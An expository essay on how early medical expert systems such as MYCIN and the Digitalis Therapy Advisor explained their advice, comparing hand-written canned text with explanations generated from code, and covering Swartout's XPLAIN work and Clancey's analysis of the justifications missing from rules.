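# Canned-Text Explanations in Expert Systems and the Problem of Keeping Them True to the Program

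## Expert systems and the explanations written into them

An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying knowledge from human experts, often in the form of if-then rules. Many of the best-known early ones were medical programs from the 1970s. A doctor typed in facts about a patient, and the program answered with a diagnosis or a prescription. Doctors had reason to ask where this advice came from. The simplest way to answer them was for a programmer to write explanatory sentences in advance, known as canned text, and have the program display the relevant one.

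Canned text takes little effort to write and can read very well, but it is written separately from the code it describes, and the system doesn't check that they match. William Swartout studied this problem as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His thesis, *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), and the journal article based on it, *XPLAIN* (1983), define canned text, identify three main faults in it and describe a system he designed to improve on it.

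### Rules, consultations and traces

MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University first described in a journal in 1973, helped doctors choose drugs for bacterial infections. Doctors often had to start treatment before the laboratory had identified the bacterium, which could take one to two days. MYCIN's knowledge was stored as rules, each joining one or more conditions to a conclusion. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe's account of later work on explanation in the same group, gives this example: if the disease state of the liver is alcoholic cirrhosis, then it is likely (0.7) that the veins of the esophagus are enlarged. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

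A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applies the rules. MYCIN's engine worked backward from a goal, a procedure known as backward chaining. Suppose the goal is to find out whether the veins of the esophagus are enlarged. The engine looks for rules that conclude something about this and finds the one above. That rule depends on the state of the liver, so the engine looks for rules that conclude something about the liver. If no rule settles the point, the program prompts the doctor for the answer and uses it to finish applying the first rule. Every question that appeared on the screen therefore came from a rule, as the MYCIN group observed in its history of the work, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. A whole session, from the opening questions to the advice, is called a consultation.

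A program can also keep an execution trace, which is a record of the questions it asked, the replies, the rules that succeeded, and the values it set while running on a particular case. The trace covers only that one patient, while the code covers every patient the program could be used on.

### The Digitalis Advisor and its medicine

Swartout tested his ideas on a program that dealt with digitalis, a family of drugs from the foxglove that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. In 1971 digitalis ranked fifth among drugs prescribed through American pharmacies. It is hard to dose safely because, by Swartout's estimate, a poisonous dose is only about twice a helpful one, whereas for aspirin it is about 20 times. He cites studies from the early 1970s that found toxic symptoms in as many as a fifth of hospital patients on the drug, with a death rate among those patients of up to 30 percent. Those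 figures help explain why dosing looked like a good job for a computer. Doctors can also mistake poisoning for too low a dose, because some of the abnormal heart rhythms it causes resemble those of a patient who has had too little digitalis, and so they may raise the dose when they should withhold it.

In a healthy heart, a small region called the sinoatrial node sets the pace. Digitalis increases automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over the pace-setting. High calcium or low potassium in the blood also increases it. When either condition is combined with digitalis, several pacemakers may compete, which raises the danger of ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and often fatal rhythm. A patient with high calcium or low potassium should therefore get less digitalis.

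Pauker, Silverman and Gorry built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor at MIT in the 1970s to apply knowledge of this sort. The program asked the doctor for data about the patient and recommended a schedule of doses, which it lowered in advance if it found a condition that makes patients more sensitive to the drug. After the patient had taken some of the drug, the doctor reported the good and bad effects, and the program adjusted its advice. In a note to a reprint of Swartout's work, the editors credit the program with an "excellent level of performance" in adjusting doses.

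The program stored its knowledge in procedures containing if-then steps, whereas MYCIN had a pool of separate rules. One short procedure checks calcium. If the level of calcium in the blood is above 10, or if the patient is receiving calcium through a vein, the program sets a reduction factor of 0.75 and adds hypercalcemia (high blood calcium) to its list of reasons for a reduction. Otherwise it removes hypercalcemia from the list and sets the factor to 1.00. A trace shows a different check on one patient. The program asked about myxedema, a condition of thyroid deficiency, and the doctor replied that it was present. The program then set the corresponding factor to 0.67 and updated three of its lists.

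### Why builders wanted explanations

Wallis and Shortliffe describe four functions of explanation. It lets builders examine the program's reasoning when they find errors during construction. It assures users that the reasoning is logical, which makes them more willing to accept the system. It may persuade them that unexpected advice is right. And it can teach users in areas where their knowledge is weak.

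At Stanford, Edward Shortliffe added a command to MYCIN that displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP, purely to help the builders find faults. The group then saw that the same rule in English would tell a doctor at least part of the reason for the question on the screen. At about that time Gorry, one of the builders of the Digitalis Advisor, published an essay on another MIT program, which gave advice on kidney failure. The program made good decisions, but he was dissatisfied with it. He argued that experts could not use or improve such a program directly unless it could explain its actions in terms a physician understands, with the steps and facts laid out so that the expert could correct them. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* calls the essay a landmark. The same chapter reports that a later survey of 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most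 important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. The survey recorded what doctors said they wanted, which may differ from what they would have used.

Swartout also thought that showing doctors the grounds for a recommendation could help them notice when a case fell outside the program's competence. Expert systems have a narrow range and rely largely on rules of thumb, which work in most cases but fail in unusual ones. The doctor is also morally and legally responsible for the result.

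These purposes do not all require the same kind of explanation. A builder looking for a fault and a doctor checking whether the advice fits an unusual patient both need an account of what the code did, including anything it did wrong. But a well-written explanation can persuade even if the code does not behave as described.

### How canned text works

In Swartout's definition of canned text, the programmer anticipates the questions and stores the answers as English text, and the program can display only those answers. Error messages are the most familiar examples. Swartout describes a medical program for adults that responds "THE PATIENT IS TOO YOUNG TO BE TREATED BY THIS PROGRAM" when someone tries to use it on an infant.

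To extend this from errors to explanations, the programmer writes the program and then attaches to each part a sentence about what that part does. When a user wants to know what the program is doing, the computer displays the sentence attached to the part it is executing. The following toy program works this way. Its calcium test is a simplified version of the Digitalis Advisor's, and the age limit is invented.

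```
step 1:  if age < 18 then display text[1] and stop
step 2:  if calcium > 10 then factor := 0.75
         else factor := 1.00
step 3:  dose := usual_dose * factor

text[1]: "The patient is too young to be treated by this program."
text[2]: "I am checking calcium because high calcium makes
          digitalis more dangerous."
text[3]: "I am adjusting the usual dose to suit this patient."

when the user types "why?":  display text[current_step]
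```

For a nine-year-old child, the program displays its message at step 1 and stops. For a seventy-year-old woman with a calcium level of 11 and a usual dose of 0.20 milligrams, it continues past step 1, sets the factor to 0.75 at step 2 and calculates a dose of 0.15 milligrams at step 3. If her doctor types "why?" during step 2, the program displays the explanation that high calcium makes digitalis more dangerous. This is a good answer, and better than many programs of the period could give.

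Only the step number, 2, connects the answer to the calculation. The last line of the listing looks up the current step and prints the text with the same number. Neither the text nor the dose is worked out from the other, so the doctor would read the same words if the patient's calcium were 9 and the program were about to leave the dose unchanged. To give a different explanation for each outcome, a programmer has to split step 2 into its branches and write a sentence for each. The main decision in using this method is how finely to divide the program, and therefore how many sentences to write, and it is left entirely to the person writing the text.

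### Fixed strings and templates

The sentences in the listing are fixed strings: they come out the same, letter for letter, on every occasion. A template is a stored sentence with gaps that the program fills with values from the current case. Two of the sentences above could become templates like this:

```
template[1]: "The patient is [age] years old. This program treats
              patients aged [minimum_age] and over."
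template[2]: "Serum calcium is [calcium], so I have multiplied
              the usual dose by [factor]."
```

The nine-year-old's doctor now learns how far the patient is from the limit. The seventy-year-old's doctor reads that serum calcium is 11 and that the program has multiplied the usual dose by 0.75. If the programmer stores the age limit in a variable and uses it in both the test and the sentence, he can later change 18 to 16 in one place and the sentence will still be right. So a template can vary anything the program holds as a value.

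A template cannot vary the words around its gaps. With a calcium level of 9, the second template yields "Serum calcium is 9, so I have multiplied the usual dose by 1.00", which is true but confusing, because the dose has not changed. The more natural wording "Serum calcium is high at [calcium], so I have reduced the dose" works for a level of 11 but is false for a level of 9. The programmer can write both versions and add a test that picks between them, but this means more text to write and a second copy of the calcium test to maintain. A gap also cannot supply the reason for the change. The program has variables for the calcium level and the factor, but none for the fact that calcium makes digitalis more dangerous, so someone has to type that fact into the fixed part of the sentence if the doctor is to read it.

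Programs that combined stored text with current values are almost as old as medical expert systems. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, cite a program that Bleich published in 1972 for assessing disorders of the body's salts and acidity. Its source code contained answers to questions a user might raise, and when given certain evidence, it displayed the associated answers with the values of some variables.

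A later and more elaborate case comes from machine translation. Tong's *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* describes JEMAH, a system that translated English into Malay and could report how it had arrived at a given word. Its report for the English "activate" alternates between three kinds of material. Templates supply the frame, with headings for the stages of the translation. Stored descriptions state what each grammar rule does, such as building an infinitive clause from "to" and a verb phrase. The record of the translation determines which rules appear, in what order, and which values each one changed. The stored descriptions are kept in a separate file, in short and long versions, with each rule's name, author and date of last modification. The order of events in the report is accurate because it comes from the record, but the account of each rule's purpose depends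 on what someone wrote in the file.

### The case for writing the text by hand

Swartout, who was arguing for a different approach, granted that canned text is a relatively easy way to add English explanations to a small program. The method needs no grammar, sentence generator or particular programming language, and it leaves the programmer free to write the code in whatever way suits the computer. The main alternative at the time, translating the code itself into English, gives readable results only if the code already has a structure and variable names that a doctor would recognize.

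Hand-written text can also be good. A cardiologist can draft the sentence about calcium, choose the term that other cardiologists use, leave out the bookkeeping and put the important point first. Because the set of sentences is finite and fixed, a second cardiologist can read every one before the program reaches a hospital. The toy program has three sentences, and a large system might have thousands, which someone could still read in full. When a program composes explanations afresh for each case, reviewers can only sample them.

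The most important argument for canned text is that a stored sentence can give a reason that appears nowhere in the code. Step 2 of the toy program compares a number with 10 and sets a factor, and it would work just as well if nobody had discovered calcium's effect on the heart. The doctor learns of that effect from the sentence attached to the step. Swartout conceded the point in the abstract of his conference paper, *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, writing that systems that translate their code or traces into English typically cannot justify what they do "without resorting to canned-text explanations". The 1983 abstract contains the same criticism of those systems but omits the phrase about canned text. As of 1981, then, a builder who wanted a program to give medical reasons, but could not take on a research project to solve the problem, had few options besides canned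 text.

Even researchers building more ambitious explainers kept some canned text. Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype stored medical knowledge as a network of causes and effects and composed its explanations from the links. Each concept and rule had a complexity score, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. By default, the program mentioned concepts whose complexity lay between the user's rating and two points above it. When the rule linking two such concepts was itself too complex for the user, the program added a "text justification", a short passage that the builder had written and attached to the rule.

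One of Wallis and Shortliffe's sample dialogues combines stored text with generated text. A user asks why bilirubin, a product of the breakdown of red blood cells, indicates the destruction of an unborn child's blood cells when it is found in the fluid around the child. The answer begins with a stored passage: the destruction releases bilirubin compounds into the child's circulation, and they pass from the child's plasma into the surrounding fluid. The program then uses its other rules to generate a caveat that the inference is less than certain, because the mother's blood may have entered the fluid through an injury or an earlier test. The builder could have encoded the stored part as a chain of rules too but chose not to. Wallis and Shortliffe defend this choice by arguing that every builder has to stop adding detail somewhere, either because nobody knows the finer mechanism or because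 it would help neither the problem-solving nor the explanation. If they are right, even a system that derives most of its explanations from its own knowledge will be unable to derive some of them, and a sentence written by a person is a reasonable substitute.

### Where programmers used it

Canned text spread furthest through commercial products. An expert-system shell provides an inference engine and some explanation commands, and the buyer adds rules for his own field. By 1990, according to Tong, almost all commercial shells had adopted MYCIN's way of explaining a particular run, which uses a trace of the run to answer why the program is asking a question and how it reached a conclusion. To explain the knowledge base itself, including what a rule was for, most of them had only canned texts that the developer attached to rules and variables.

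Tong makes this observation in general terms, without naming or counting products. Other descriptions of the field agree with it. The abstract of *Explanation production by expert planners* calls the explanation facilities of most existing systems "quite primitive" and traces their output to canned text or to direct translation of the knowledge structures. Lacave and Díez judged in 2004 that most expert systems then in use gave poorer explanations than MYCIN had.

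Early computer-aided instruction also answered students with canned responses, which its designers, in Swartout's summary, found too constraining. Some of them went on to build programs that taught the rules of an expert system. William Clancey's tutor GUIDON, for example, used MYCIN's rules and patient cases as lesson material. Those rules had their own explanation problems, and more advanced projects then tried to represent explicitly the subject matter and the methods of solving problems in it.

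The most favorable report on canned text in Swartout's survey is of a system that combined it with explanation taken directly from the program. He credits this 1982 work by Kastner, Weiss and Kulikowski with good explanations in a limited domain, the selection of a therapy by rules of precedence. *A Precedence Scheme for Selection and Explanation of Therapies*, an earlier two-page paper catalogued under Kastmer and Weiss (1981), describes how the selection works. The system planned treatment for patients with herpes simplex of the eye. Its precedence rules settle which of two competing therapies should come first, and a sorting procedure orders the candidates to satisfy all of these rules. According to the abstract, this approach lends itself to automatic explanation of the choices. Nearly every question about such a list is about why one treatment comes before another, and the answer can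 be sought in the rule that ordered them, so a writer can prepare well for the questions users will ask.

Swartout made three objections to canned text as a general method. Programmers can change the code and the text independently, which makes it difficult to keep the explanations consistent with what the program does. Programmers must also foresee every question a user might ask and write the answer, which he considered nearly impossible for a large system. Finally, the program has no conceptual model of what it displays, since the computer handles all strings in much the same way, whatever they mean.

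## Why a program's code does not contain its reasons

When programmers write the explanatory text and the code separately, the two can disagree. One remedy is to have the computer produce the text from the code. Several groups did this in the 1970s. Their programs printed accurate accounts of their own workings, but doctors often could not find what they wanted to know in these accounts.

### Description and justification

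A description is an account of what a program does or did. "If serum calcium is above 10, the program sets the reduction factor to 0.75" describes the code, and "the program set this patient's factor to 0.75" describes one run of it. A justification is an account of why what the program does is reasonable. Swartout bases it on the principles of the field, in this case calcium's effect on automaticity.

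A programmer can check the description by reading the code or the trace, but only someone who knows cardiology can check the justification. If researchers discovered that calcium had no effect on automaticity, the justification would be false, but the description would still be true. If a programmer deleted the calcium test, calcium would still affect automaticity, but that fact would no longer justify anything in the program.

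Swartout compares an expert system to a cook following a recipe. The cook can bake a good cake without knowing why the recipe calls for flour or baking powder, and a program can give good advice without any record of the reasoning behind its rules.

### Turning a rule into English

Code paraphrase means translating a program's rules, code or trace into English. Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS to explain and extend MYCIN, and *Explanation* (1980), a draft chapter on TEIRESIAS, sets out four steps for producing such explanations. The first is to choose the smallest event worth reporting, which for MYCIN was the use of a single rule. The second is to alter the inference engine to record every such event. The third is to pick a framework that makes the record intelligible, in this case the tree of goals and subgoals that backward chaining produces. The fourth is to write a program that reads the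 record and answers questions in terms of the tree. The command WHY moves up the tree from a question to the goal it serves, and HOW moves down from a goal to the rules that achieve it.

The rules themselves also have to become English. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, show Rule 009, which identifies a bacterium from its Gram stain (a dye test) and its shape, in both forms:

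```
IF    (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)     The gram stain of the organism is gramneg, and
      (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)     the morphology of the organism is coccus
THEN  (CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY      There is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that
       NEISSERIA TALLY 800)         the identity of the organism is Neisseria
```

CNTXT stands for whatever the rule is about, here an organism. SAME and CONCLUDE come from a library of 60 functions, each with a template. The medical attributes also have stored wording, in a property called TRANS. For an organism's identity, the wording is "THE IDENTITY OF *", and the program replaces the asterisk with the organism's name. Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System* that yes-or-no attributes needed a different pattern because the usual one would have produced "THE FEBRILE OF PATIENT-1 IS YES". Their stored phrases take the form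 "* IS FEBRILE", and the program drops the "yes".

This arrangement saves a great deal of writing. Scott and colleagues point out that a new rule made from the standard components needs no new text. MYCIN grew from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 by 1978, and with canned text, someone would have had to write an explanation for each added rule.

### What MYCIN could answer

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces part of a MYCIN session about a patient called J. Smith. MYCIN asks whether Smith is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defenses against infection. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints Rule 343, which concludes that Smith is definitely not immunosuppressed if he is not a compromised host. The doctor types WHY again and gets Rule 395, which concludes that Smith has definitely not received corticosteroids, drugs that dampen the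 immune system, if he is not immunosuppressed. A third WHY brings up Rule 543, the rule that led to the first question. The program has already established that Smith has bacterial meningitis and that the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial. Under this rule, if he is also receiving corticosteroids, there is evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas*.

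The doctor then answers the original question with "no". After the consultation, a user can ask whether the program considered steroids. The program replies that Rule 543 could have used this information but the relevant condition was already known to be false. If the user asks how this was determined, the program cites Rule 395 and the doctor's answer to question 23.

These answers are useful partly because they expose a weakness. The program concluded with certainty 1.0 that Smith had not received corticosteroids, although in this chain of reasoning it had asked only about his defenses in general. A doctor who knew Smith was taking steroids could find the faulty step and the rule behind it. A canned sentence about steroids and meningitis, however well written, would not have revealed the problem.

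The doctor cannot learn from any of this why steroids point to *E. coli*. In the program, WHY always means "in what rule does this goal appear, and what goal does that rule reach a conclusion about?" The answer therefore describes what the program's question is for. *Explanation* lists other things a user might mean, such as why the program asked this question instead of another, or why it asked now. It also describes a user who reads that a certain kind of bacterium acquired in a hospital is likely to be *Pseudomonas* and wants to know why. Some bacteria are very common in hospitals, but MYCIN had no representation of this fact. A user could go on to ask why they are common there, and so on without end, but MYCIN could not answer even the first question.

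### How closely the text follows the code

The main advantage of paraphrase is that the program generates its text from the code it runs. If an expert lowers the 0.8 in Rule 009 to 0.6, the next printout shows 0.6. Swartout considers consistency between explanation and code "assured". Davis put accuracy above every other aim in his design, including readability, and *Explanation* acknowledges a temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behavior was unimpressive.

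The guarantee covers less than it seems to, however, because the sentences still consist of fragments that somebody wrote. The word "is" in Rule 009, for example, translates the function SAME, which Shortliffe defined to hold whenever the certainty of a value exceeds 0.2. If the program has evidence of 0.7 that an organism is a streptococcus and 0.3 that it is a staphylococcus, conditions requiring each identity are both satisfied, and each appears in English as a flat statement of what the organism is. MYCIN does keep the two numbers and uses them to weaken its conclusions, but the doctor cannot tell this from the wording. If a programmer raised the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5, rules that use SAME would behave differently, but their English translations would not change.

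Davis ran into this problem with TEIRESIAS. *Explanation* reports that the "canned" English phrases for such functions were "often unclear", so TEIRESIAS added the numerical definition at the end of some answers. For example, after stating that an organism's category was "known, but not with certainty", it added that this meant a certainty of at least 0.2 and below 1.0.

Other fragments were only clumsily worded. One expert gave the MYCIN group the rule that an organism is probably one of the bacteria that normally live where the infection entered the body, unless its stain, shape or need for oxygen doesn't match theirs. The program's version, which Shortliffe calls "somewhat stilted", describes the organism and "the members you are considering" as agreeing on the properties "GRAM MORPH AIR", which are three variable names.

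The explainer also contained assumptions about how the rest of the program worked. Davis had built the goal tree into the explanation routines instead of giving them a description of the inference engine to read. According to *Explanation*, almost any change to the way MYCIN chose and applied its rules therefore meant rewriting the routines. Much of the final selection of drugs was in complex LISP code, which TEIRESIAS could not explain. Paraphrase ties text only to the code that the explainer reads, which in MYCIN was the rules.

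### Bookkeeping

The original Digitalis Advisor paraphrased its procedures. Its account of the calcium check is a numbered outline with indented substeps, which a reader could follow with patience. Its account of the myxedema check is harder to follow because it includes every change to three lists, as well as the step that sets the reduction factor to 0.67. The account shows that the program added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions" and the "reasons of reduction" and removed it from the "degradable conditions", and it names the four conditions left there.

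Swartout calls the changes to the lists "somewhat mystifying", even though the program keeps the lists to record why it reduced the dose. The changes are there because a computer needs an instruction for things that a physician does without thinking. A doctor who notices a thyroid deficiency remembers it, whereas the program must store it on a list. The paraphrasing routine cannot distinguish the medical step from the clerical ones, since all of them change a variable's value, so it describes them all in the same way. The doctor would be most interested to learn that the program is about to lower the dose, but the paraphrase indicates this only through the number 0.67.

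TEIRESIAS could leave out dull steps, but its method worked only on MYCIN's rules. It scored each rule by the negative logarithm of its certainty factor. A rule that a Gram-positive, rod-shaped organism is a Gram-positive rod is true by definition, so it has a certainty factor of 1.0 and scores zero. With natural logarithms, a rule with a factor of 0.8 scores about 0.22 and one with a factor of 0.3 scores about 1.20. The program scaled the total distance from the current question to the top goal to 10, so a user who typed "WHY 4" received a single answer covering about four-tenths of that distance.

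*Explanation* acknowledges the defects of this measure. Certainty factors are not probabilities, so the logarithm has no formal basis. The score does not depend on what the user already knows, so the steroid rule would score highly however many times the doctor had seen it. It also rates a step by how doubtful it is, which is a poor guide to whether a doctor would care about it.

Cutting the clerical steps from the thyroid account would have shortened it without supplying a reason. When a doctor asked the Digitalis Advisor why it needed the calcium level, it answered that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step in this was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This answer is true and follows the code exactly. The toy program's canned sentence, that high calcium makes digitalis more dangerous, answers the question better, but a builder could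 add it only by typing it in.

### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

The best-known illustration of the gap is a rule from MYCIN: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." A paraphrase would only repeat the rule without explaining it. Clancey fills in the missing steps. In a young child, tetracycline undergoes chelation, a chemical binding that leaves deposits of the drug in growing bone. This discolors the permanent teeth, which is an undesirable change to the body, so the doctor should not give the drug.

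Clancey's account of why such steps are missing applies well beyond MYCIN. The steps are the same for every patient, so the program does not need to go through them. An if-then rule is there to treat different cases differently, so it has to mention the child's age. But tetracycline acts the same way in growing bone in all the patients the rule is meant for, so a test for it would use computing time and never change the result. The same is true of calcium's effect on the heart. Economical code therefore tends to leave out the very facts that justify it. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) give another example, a MYCIN rule that guides the choice of the antibiotic carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic. The rule does not mention that the two reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

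The omission matters when a case is unusual. A doctor who knows that the harm is stained teeth can weigh it against a dangerous infection that no other available drug will treat, while one who has only the rule must either obey it or ignore it. Even the full chain explains why there should be an age limit but not why the limit should be 8, and Clancey gave the age as 7 when he quoted the rule again ten years later.

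### Clancey's account of the missing knowledge

While working on his tutor GUIDON, Clancey found that MYCIN's rules had four kinds of justification. An identification rule uses the properties of a class. For example, an organism with a certain stain, shape and response to oxygen may be a *Bacteroides*. A world-fact rule uses common knowledge, such as that a male patient is not pregnant. A domain-fact rule follows from a definition in the field. For example, a patient who took a drug by mouth that the gut absorbs poorly did not receive it adequately, because adequate administration means that enough of the drug reaches the body. Clancey thinks naming the property, fact or definition is enough to justify these three kinds of rule.

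The fourth kind, the causal rule, is the difficult one, and includes Rule 543 and the tetracycline rule. Most of MYCIN's causal rules describe complications, where doctors know that one condition leads to another but do not fully understand under what circumstances. According to Clancey, the certainty factors in these rules generally combine the strength of the association with a judgment of how important it is to consider the diagnosis when choosing treatment. The English phrase "there is evidence that" conveys only the strength of the association. A doctor could therefore read a number as a measure of likelihood when the expert had raised it because missing the disease would be dangerous.

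To describe what a causal rule omits, Clancey divides the knowledge around it into support, structure and strategy. Support is the causal argument itself, which for Rule 543 is that steroids impair the immune response and so leave the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body. Structure is the set of classifications that connect the rule to other knowledge. For example, steroid treatment is one of several things that compromise a patient's defenses, and *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Pseudomonas* are all Gram-negative rods. MYCIN recorded very little of this structure, and its knowledge base never explicitly stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Strategy is the plan for deciding what to consider next, such as looking early for factors that widen the range of possible causes.

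MYCIN's strategy was present only in the order in which things were written. Rule 543 mentions meningitis in its first condition and bacterial infection in its third, so the program settles the general question before the specific one. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, find the same order in a rule about patients who live in crowded conditions, and observe that MYCIN could not explain it because much of what went into writing the rules was "either lost or made implicit". Some conditions served only to prevent silly questions. One rule requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age has no bearing on the diagnosis, though it looks like medical evidence when the rule is paraphrased. It is there because the rule's writers assumed that children are not alcoholics.

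Other choices in the code had no reason behind them. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the rules were numbered only by the order in which people had entered them. The program could ask about alcoholism before steroids just because Rule 535 came before Rule 543. A writer preparing canned text might well supply a sensible medical reason for this order, and doctors would probably find the explanation convincing even though it was false.

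### Whether the experts had the reasons

Swartout thought that the reasoning designers go through when they create an expert system is "precisely what is required" to justify it, and that this reasoning is lost because nobody records it. With his system, XPLAIN, he tried to record it while the program was being written. Anyone who asks an expert to supply canned justifications similarly assumes that the expert has the reasons ready and only needs to write them down.

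The experts who supply a program's rules may not know the reasons for them either. Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, and he reported that they "very often can't explain" why the rules are correct. Others gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they consciously went through. Clancey concluded that most of MYCIN's rules were habits of thought that had developed to cope with ordinary cases, rather than summaries of longer arguments that the experts had worked out.

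Clancey does not say how many physicians his group asked or how often they failed, so his informal observation cannot show how common the problem was. Its frequency probably varies by field. The effect of calcium on the heart was textbook physiology that a cardiologist could look up. Many of the meningitis rules joined an observation directly to a conclusion, and the doctors who used them had less reason to remember the intermediate steps.

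An expert pressed for a reason may also give a wrong one. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis, and they remembered this by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. The rule was sound, but Clancey reports that biological research had discredited this explanation, which remained useful as a memory aid.

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that as a new member of the MYCIN project in 1975 he wrote an essay asking why the tetracycline rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. At the time he labeled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he later decided that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been a better label. He also criticized the old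 view that experts stored knowledge in their heads and engineers merely copied it out.

He also stopped seeing justifications, or support knowledge, as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now preferred to call them a design rationale, an account of what was wrong with the previous version of the model and why the builders changed it. He argued that people can find any number of rationalizations for or against a rule as circumstances change, so a justification should help improve the model rather than claim to settle whether it is true. He still thought the division into strategy, structure and support held up.

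This is a persuasive account of how people come to write justifications, but some justifications are still better than others. Whether tetracycline leaves deposits in growing bone is a question of fact, and research can refute a stated reason, as it did with the glucose story. A design rationale also makes factual claims, about what the earlier version did and what went wrong with it. Some researchers defend explanations composed after the fact, but their defense holds only if the facts in those explanations are right.

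A stored justification can therefore be false when it is first written, before anyone changes the program. Test cases will not reveal the error, because they test only the rule, not the reason given for it. A meningitis rule with the glucose story attached would give the same advice as before and pass the same tests. Someone has to check the justification separately against medical knowledge, and it helps to know who made the claim. When MYCIN displayed the rule about crowded conditions, it printed "Author: Yu" underneath. This did not explain why crowding matters, but it identified someone the doctor could ask.

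## Anticipating what users will ask

Someone who writes explanations by hand has to know the right answers and, as Swartout objected, foresee the questions. A canned-text program can display only the answers stored in it, and people store answers only to questions they expect. Users of a large system will also ask questions that nobody expected, so some of their questions will get no answer or an answer to a different question.

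By definition, the program can display only what it has stored. Stored answers almost certainly cover only expected questions, although a sentence written for one question sometimes answers another. For instance, the toy program's sentence about calcium would also help a doctor who wondered whether calcium matters at all in a patient on digitalis. The argument therefore depends on its claim about what users ask, which needs evidence.

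The conclusion is also fairly modest, since human consultants can't answer every question either. A builder needs to know what share of users' questions the system can answer (its coverage) and whether the questions it misses are important.

### The trials of spring 1979

In the spring of 1979, Swartout ran informal trials to find out what users of the Digitalis Advisor wanted to know. Medical students and fellows (doctors in specialist training) ran the program and asked questions aloud as they thought of them. He answered them himself and later worked from transcripts of the taped sessions. He did no formal analysis, but the transcripts suggested three kinds of question.

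Some questions were about the program's methods. One user asked, "How do you calculate your body store goal?", meaning the program's target for the amount of the drug in the patient's body, and added that the goal was a little lower than expected. Other questions were about the reasons for the program's recommendations. One user wanted to know why the dose should go down temporarily, and Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis even when it isn't heart surgery.

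The remaining questions were about what the program's questions meant. The program had asked whether the patient's renal (kidney) function was stable or unstable. The patient's kidney function was abnormal but not changing, and the user wasn't sure whether this counted as "stable". Swartout said it did.

A paraphrase of the code could answer the questions about methods, and Swartout designed XPLAIN to answer the requests for justification as well. XPLAIN did not handle questions about meaning, which Swartout thought would require a program that could model the difference between what a user takes a term to mean and how the program uses it.

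The confusion over "stable" could have affected the treatment. Much of the digitalis in the body leaves in the urine, so doctors have to consider kidney function when they judge a patient's response. A doctor who chose "unstable" for this patient would have given the program false information. A canned note beside the question, explaining that "stable" means unchanging, even if abnormal, could easily have prevented the mistake. The builders knew the medicine well but hadn't added one, presumably because the word was clear to the people who chose it.

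The trials therefore support the claim that users ask things builders don't foresee, but they give little evidence of how often this happens. Swartout does not report how many people took part, how many questions they asked or how the questions divided among the three kinds. He also encouraged questions by inviting them and being there to reply. Doctors typing to a computer on a busy ward might ask fewer. The trials also suggest that recording a few sessions is a practical remedy, since doing so exposed a gap that one sentence could fill.

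### Counting the possible answers

The number of answers can grow quickly. Suppose a program records ten findings about each patient, and each finding is either present or absent. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patient profiles. A writer would need 1,024 fixed strings to describe each profile separately, and an eleventh finding would double that number.

If the program chooses among twenty recommendations, a doctor could ask why it chose one rather than another, which makes 20 × 19, or 380, possible questions. The order matters because the reason for giving one patient drug A rather than drug B is not the reason for giving another patient B rather than A. If the reason can also depend on the patient's profile, each of the 1,024 profiles needs nineteen written answers, one for each rejected recommendation, for a total of 19,456.

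Templates eliminate most of this work. If the writer supplies two sentences for each finding, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent, the program can describe any of the 1,024 profiles by combining ten of those twenty sentences. For the comparisons, the builder could rate each recommendation on effectiveness, side effects and cost. With these 60 ratings, one template of the form "I preferred [A] to [B] because it is better on [property]" covers all 380 questions, provided that the program actually chooses by comparing the ratings.

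Assembling sentences in this way works less well when findings interact. A patient might have two conditions that each call for a slightly lower dose but together call for stopping the drug, and two separate sentences about small reductions would mislead the doctor. Ten findings make 45 pairs. A writer has to check them all but needs extra sentences only for the pairs that interact. That is manageable, though a hundred findings make 4,950 pairs. Even so, the very large totals are mainly a problem for fixed strings.

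It can also be hard to tell which comparison a user has in mind. Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, use an idea from the philosophy of science, that a "why" question asks why an event happened rather than one of a set of alternatives, called its contrast class. Their example is the bank robber Willy Sutton. When a priest asked him why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all.

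The question about the temporary reduction is ambiguous in the same way. The user might have been asking why the program would lower the dose instead of leaving it alone, or why the reduction should be temporary instead of permanent. In this case, the upcoming operation explains both. The user who found the body store goal "a little lower than I anticipated" was asking about the method, but probably also wanted to know why the figure wasn't higher, which a correct account of the formula might not have explained.

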